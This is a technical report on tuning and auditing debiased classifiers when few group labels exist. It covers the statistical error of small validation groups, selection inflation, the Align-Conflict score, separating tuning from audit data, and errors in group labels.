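When the true accuracy is 85%, an estimate from 13 examples has a standard error of about 10 points. Choosing the candidate with the highest score adds a second error, because this tends to select scores that chance has raised. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by an average of about 1.2 standard errors for 5 candidates, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100.

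| Examples in the group | Standard error at 85% accuracy | 95% margin | Average excess of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 points | ±19 | 14, limited by the ceiling at 100% |
| 50 | 5 points | ±10 | 9 |
| 133 (Waterbirds) | 3.1 points | ±6.1 | 6 |
| 182 (CelebA) | 2.6 points | ±5.2 | 5 |
| 196 | 2.6 points | ±5.0 | 5 |
| 500 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 | 3 |

With 13 examples, each candidate has a 12% chance of classifying all of them correctly, so the chance that at least one of 20 candidates does so is 92%. On average two or three will, and the developer then has no basis for choosing between them.

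Assuming independence is pessimistic, because a developer scores every candidate on the same examples and the candidates tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for 20 candidates falls from 1.9 to 1.3 standard errors. Early stopping, however, adds many candidates. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds, although neighbouring epochs give similar models and so add less to the excess than the same number of independent candidates would.

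Estimating a group's accuracy with a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 196 examples from that group if the accuracy is 85%, and about 384 if it is 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. The rarest group in each of the full Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets has fewer than 196 examples.

Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's validation images, so finding 196 of them by labelling images at random would take about 21,400 gender labels. But the developer already has the hair-colour labels, and 6% of the blond faces are men, so labelling only blond faces would need about 3,300. This does not distort the group's measured accuracy as long as the developer picks the blond faces at random. Picking faces that a model has misclassified would also turn up many blond men, but it would make their accuracy look too low.

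### Selection with two examples per group

A 2026 comparison of debiasing methods, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used even smaller groups. It tested the methods on five image datasets: artificial squares, CelebA faces classified as smiling or not, CelebA faces classified by hair colour, tissue slides from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. The first four each came in two versions with different patterns of bias. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, including eight training and two validation images from each minority group.

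The researchers selected most models by average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. With two images in a group, one mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5. Even two correct answers are weak evidence of high accuracy, because a model with a true accuracy of 22% would get both right about one time in twenty.

The validation scores were often far too high. On one version of the tissue slides, the standard model had an average group accuracy of 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set. The scores also sometimes ranked the candidates incorrectly, which matters more for tuning than inflation does. The method P-ClArC removes the component associated with the shortcut from the network's internal representation at a chosen layer. On one version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC acted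 on layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On the squares, where the shortcut is the brightness of the background, both accuracies were highest at the same layer.

Another method, RR-ClArC, penalises a network for being sensitive to the shortcut. The researchers ran it on the squares with true group labels and again with inferred labels that were almost entirely correct. Average group accuracy on the test set was 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with the inferred ones. Using the true labels should not lower accuracy by seven points, so unstable selection and training probably caused the difference.

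The researchers observed that methods with few settings were less affected. This fits the calculation above, in which a longer search gives more candidates a chance to classify two images correctly by luck. A developer with very few labelled examples can therefore reduce the risk by trying fewer settings.

### A score for both kinds of example

Worst-group accuracy depends on a single group, which makes it noisy when that group is small. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, proposed tuning on a combined measure, the Align-Conflict score. They had found that several debiasing papers never stated how the researchers chose their settings. Their score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

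$$\text{AC}=\frac{2\,a\,c}{a+c}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on bias-aligned validation examples and $c$ is the accuracy on bias-conflicting ones. A harmonic mean is high only if both parts are. The two invented models from the start of the report, with accuracies of 98% and 40% for model A and 94% and 80% for model B, score 57% and 86%, so the less biased model wins even on skewed data.

Lee and colleagues tuned nine methods, including standard training, by overall accuracy and by the Align-Conflict score. They varied the share of bias-conflicting examples in the training and validation data. The table gives the average accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, first for tuning by overall accuracy and then by the Align-Conflict score. In BFFHQ, a set of face images, the model predicts age, which correlates with gender.

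| Bias-conflicting share | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.3% → 52.1% | 24.3% → 35.2% | 51.1% → 51.3% |
| 1% | 36.1% → 54.8% | 39.5% → 51.1% | 58.3% → 59.8% |
| 2% | 34.4% → 54.9% | 58.6% → 63.3% | 66.1% → 68.3% |
| 5% | 42.8% → 61.1% | 79.4% → 79.6% | 76.2% → 79.1% |
| 20% | 65.1% → 69.9% | 90.4% → 90.5% | 90.7% → 91.2% |

The new score helped in every case, but the gains ranged from almost nothing to 20 points. They were smallest on the digits when 5% or more of the examples broke the correlation. When the share is 20%, these examples already count considerably toward overall accuracy.

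Someone must label each validation example as bias-aligned or bias-conflicting to compute the score, so it is not label-free. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a criterion that doesn't need these labels. The score also pools all bias-conflicting examples. On Waterbirds at the original training proportions, landbirds on water would make up about three-quarters of that pool. Pooling makes the score less noisy, but a model could score well overall while failing on waterbirds on land.

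Lee and colleagues also found that when 20% of examples were bias-conflicting, the debiasing methods that used no group information in training often did worse than standard training. On BFFHQ, for example, Learning from Failure reached 83.6% on an unbiased test set, compared with 95.5% for standard training. A developer should therefore keep standard training among the candidates.

### Why tuning and audit need separate examples

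Tuning compares candidates to find the best one, and an audit measures how good the chosen one is. An error that affects every candidate equally does no harm in tuning, because the order stays the same, but it makes the audit's result wrong.

Using the same examples for tuning and audit inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose a developer requires 80% accuracy in every group, has 182 labelled blond men, and has tried 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 78% in that group. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best-scoring one will average about 84% and appear to pass. On new examples, the same model would average 78%.

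Splitting the labels removes this inflation but makes the estimate from each part less precise. With 91 blond men in each half, the margin of error at 85% accuracy widens from about 5 points to about 7. A developer who selects without group labels, for example by worst-class accuracy or on inferred groups, may end up with a worse model but can audit it with all the true labels and so avoids this loss of precision.

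The separation must also hold over time. If a developer adjusts a model after it fails the audit and measures it on the same examples again, those examples have become tuning data, and ten rounds of this amount to a search over ten candidates.

Orgad and Belinkov recommend an audit of this kind to anyone who uses BLIND. They warn that a debiasing method can create "a false sense of confidence", and that this danger is greater without group labels because remaining bias is harder to find. They advise developers to identify the harms that users may suffer, choose fairness metrics that fit those harms, and collect a small labelled validation set to check the system on those metrics.

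### A workable procedure

The advice and the calculations above suggest the following steps:

1. Before training, write down the groups, the fairness metric and the score that counts as a pass.
2. Draw a random sample within each class and label its groups, taking more examples from classes where the group of interest is rare.
3. Divide the labelled sample into a tuning part and an audit set, keeping all of one person's examples in the same part. If the sample contains only a few dozen people from the rarest group, use it all for the audit.
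4. Select a model on the tuning part, or without group labels. Include standard training among the candidates, and try fewer settings if the groups are small.
5. Freeze the model and measure it once on the audit set. Report the number of examples, the accuracy and the margin for every group.
6. If the model fails, collect a new audit set before testing a revised one.

Reporting every group's accuracy matters because worst-group accuracy tends to be underestimated, unlike the best score in a search, which tends to be overestimated. If a model is equally accurate on four groups and each has 196 examples, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 2.6 points below the true figure on average. Readers who see all four accuracies with their margins of error can tell that the groups may not differ.

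People other than the developers can run the audit. Where law or confidentiality keeps the group labels from developers, a compliance team can hold the audit set and report a single final measurement, which reveals much less about the labels than scores for every configuration in a search would.

### Training on the labels instead

A developer could also use the labelled examples to train the model. In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on a small labelled sample to predict group labels, used it to fill in the missing labels in the training set, and then trained the final model with group DRO. On four image datasets, with group labels for 1% to 33% of the examples, BARACK did better than methods that used no group information. The researchers still set aside as many labelled validation examples as labelled training ones, and used them to select both the classifier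 and the final model.

Their theory shows how accurate the predicted labels must be. If the group classifier is wrong on at most a share $r$ of each group, and the rarest group is a share $q$ of the data, then with high probability the final model's worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and the notation hides constants and logarithms. The second term shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whereas training on only the $m$ labelled examples gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt{qm}$. The first term is the price of wrong labels. If the rarest group is 1% of the data and the classifier misplaces 1% of everyone else into it, the misplaced examples are about as numerous as the real members.

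More recent results from To and colleagues help compare the value of labels in training and in tuning. They cover several methods, with and without validation group labels. CRT retrains a network's last layer, as DFR does, but uses the labels only for tuning. The ensemble in the table is To and colleagues' own method. The figures are worst-group accuracies, and all the methods start from the same kind of standard model.

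| Method | Use of the labels | CelebA, without → with | CivilComments, without → with | MultiNLI, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | Tuning | 69.6% → 70.4% | 67.8% → 68.5% | 65.4% → 65.4% |
| DFR | Tuning and training | 73.7% → 86.3% | 64.4% → 66.5% | 63.8% → 63.8% |
| Ensemble | Tuning and training | 81.9% → 87.7% | 69.9% → 71.5% | 69.3% → 74.8% |

On CelebA, CRT gained less than a point from using the labels for tuning, while DFR gained more than 12 from using them for both tuning and training. But CRT adjusts only one layer, so it had little to gain from tuning. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, class reweighting gained 12 points on CelebA from using the labels for tuning alone. Tuning with labels helps most when a method's results depend heavily on its settings, as JTT's do.

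All these gains come from full validation sets, which have thousands of labels for most datasets. The 2026 reproducibility study tested DFR with far fewer labels. It retrained the last layer on eight images from each of four groups for every dataset except the follicles, where it used 93 images per group. Average group accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on the two versions of the hair-colour task, and from 72.5% to 82.7% on the follicles.

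Another difference was that the researchers took the images from the data on which the model had already trained. In most cases the model already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed almost nothing. On the follicles, it started with 81.6% correct. The researchers reused training data to keep the comparison between methods equal, and say that this probably made DFR less effective. A developer who wants to train on a few group labels should put them on examples the model has not seen.

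The same study tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which uses annotators' time differently. The method alters images until the model changes its prediction, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original class. It needs no group labels and had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine comparisons. However, the researchers replaced the human expert with a model trained on group-balanced data, so group labels influenced the result indirectly.

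Whichever way a developer trains the model, the audit needs its own examples. The model may have memorised the labelled examples it trained on, in which case its accuracy on them wouldn't show how well it performs on new ones.

### Errors in the group labels

Small errors in group labels can hide a large difference between groups. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the standard model correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women. Suppose an annotator labels the gender of CelebA's 3,056 blond validation faces and gets 2% wrong. About 57 of the 2,874 women end up labelled as men, while only about 4 of the 182 men end up labelled as women. Nearly a quarter of the "men" are then women, and the measured accuracy for men becomes

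$$0.76\times 47.2\%+0.24\times 89.1\%\approx 57\%$$

Errors in 2% of the labels have made the worst group look ten points better. The effect is large because, as in BARACK's bound, what matters is the number of errors relative to the size of the group. A second annotator could remove most of the contamination by checking only the 236 or so faces labelled as men.

Automatic labels can be much worse. The 2026 study inferred group labels by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. This produced no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. In one version of the smiling task, only 20% of the images placed in one minority group belonged there. Such noise also affected model selection. Using RR-ClArC with the inferred labels, the researchers selected a model with 57.0% average group accuracy on the test set. Another of their top 20 candidates would have come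 close to the 68.7% they obtained with true labels.

A correctly recorded label can also measure the wrong thing. Orgad and Belinkov treat the pronouns in Bias in Bios as a sign of how people identify themselves, but the dataset's two gender categories leave out anyone who is neither a woman nor a man. An audit that uses the dialect labels in the tweet data measures how well a model handles a dialect, which may differ from how well it serves Black users. Annotators of photographs can record only how a person's gender or race appears.

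Asking people directly avoids this guesswork, but some will decline to answer. If they differ from the people who answer, the audit's results apply only to those who answered. Developers should therefore report how many people declined and where the labels came from.

### Intersecting groups and groups nobody labelled

A model can serve women and Black people well on average, yet fail Black women. Detecting this failure requires enough examples from the combined group, and groups quickly get smaller as attributes are combined. If two attributes are independent and each applies to 10% of people, both apply to 1%, so a random sample would need about 19,600 people to include 196 with both. Orgad and Belinkov note that group annotations often ignore such combinations, and they leave open how BLIND affects them.

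Checking many combinations also produces false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 85% for each of 20 groups, and the audit samples 50 people from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average around 75%. A developer who suspects a particular combination can name it before the audit and collect extra examples for it. Low scores in other combinations are better treated as tentative until they are tested on new data.

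Auditing overlapping groups takes fewer annotated examples than auditing the same number of separate groups, because one example can count towards several. CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, formed from eight identities and two classes, and a comment that mentions both Muslims and women counts towards a group for each. Overlap is harder to handle in training, because standard group DRO requires groups that do not overlap. Liu and colleagues therefore reduced the 16 groups to four, based on the class and on whether a comment mentioned any identity.

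In the 2026 study, clustering twice found groups that the researchers had not planned to label. In the tissue slides, it picked out images with a black bar across them, all of which belonged to the healthy class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Both patterns probably arose by chance when the researchers drew their small samples. The researchers could not measure how these patterns affected accuracy, because they had labels only for the shortcuts they had planned.

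Small datasets make accidental shortcuts like these more likely, so it helps to check the tuning part for patterns in the model's mistakes before the audit. Annotators can also add new labels to an audit set later. If users report that a model fails on faces in front of dark backgrounds, an annotator can add background labels to the existing audit images. Those images give an uninflated estimate of the model's performance on the new group too, as long as nobody has used them to train or select the model and they include enough of the group's members.
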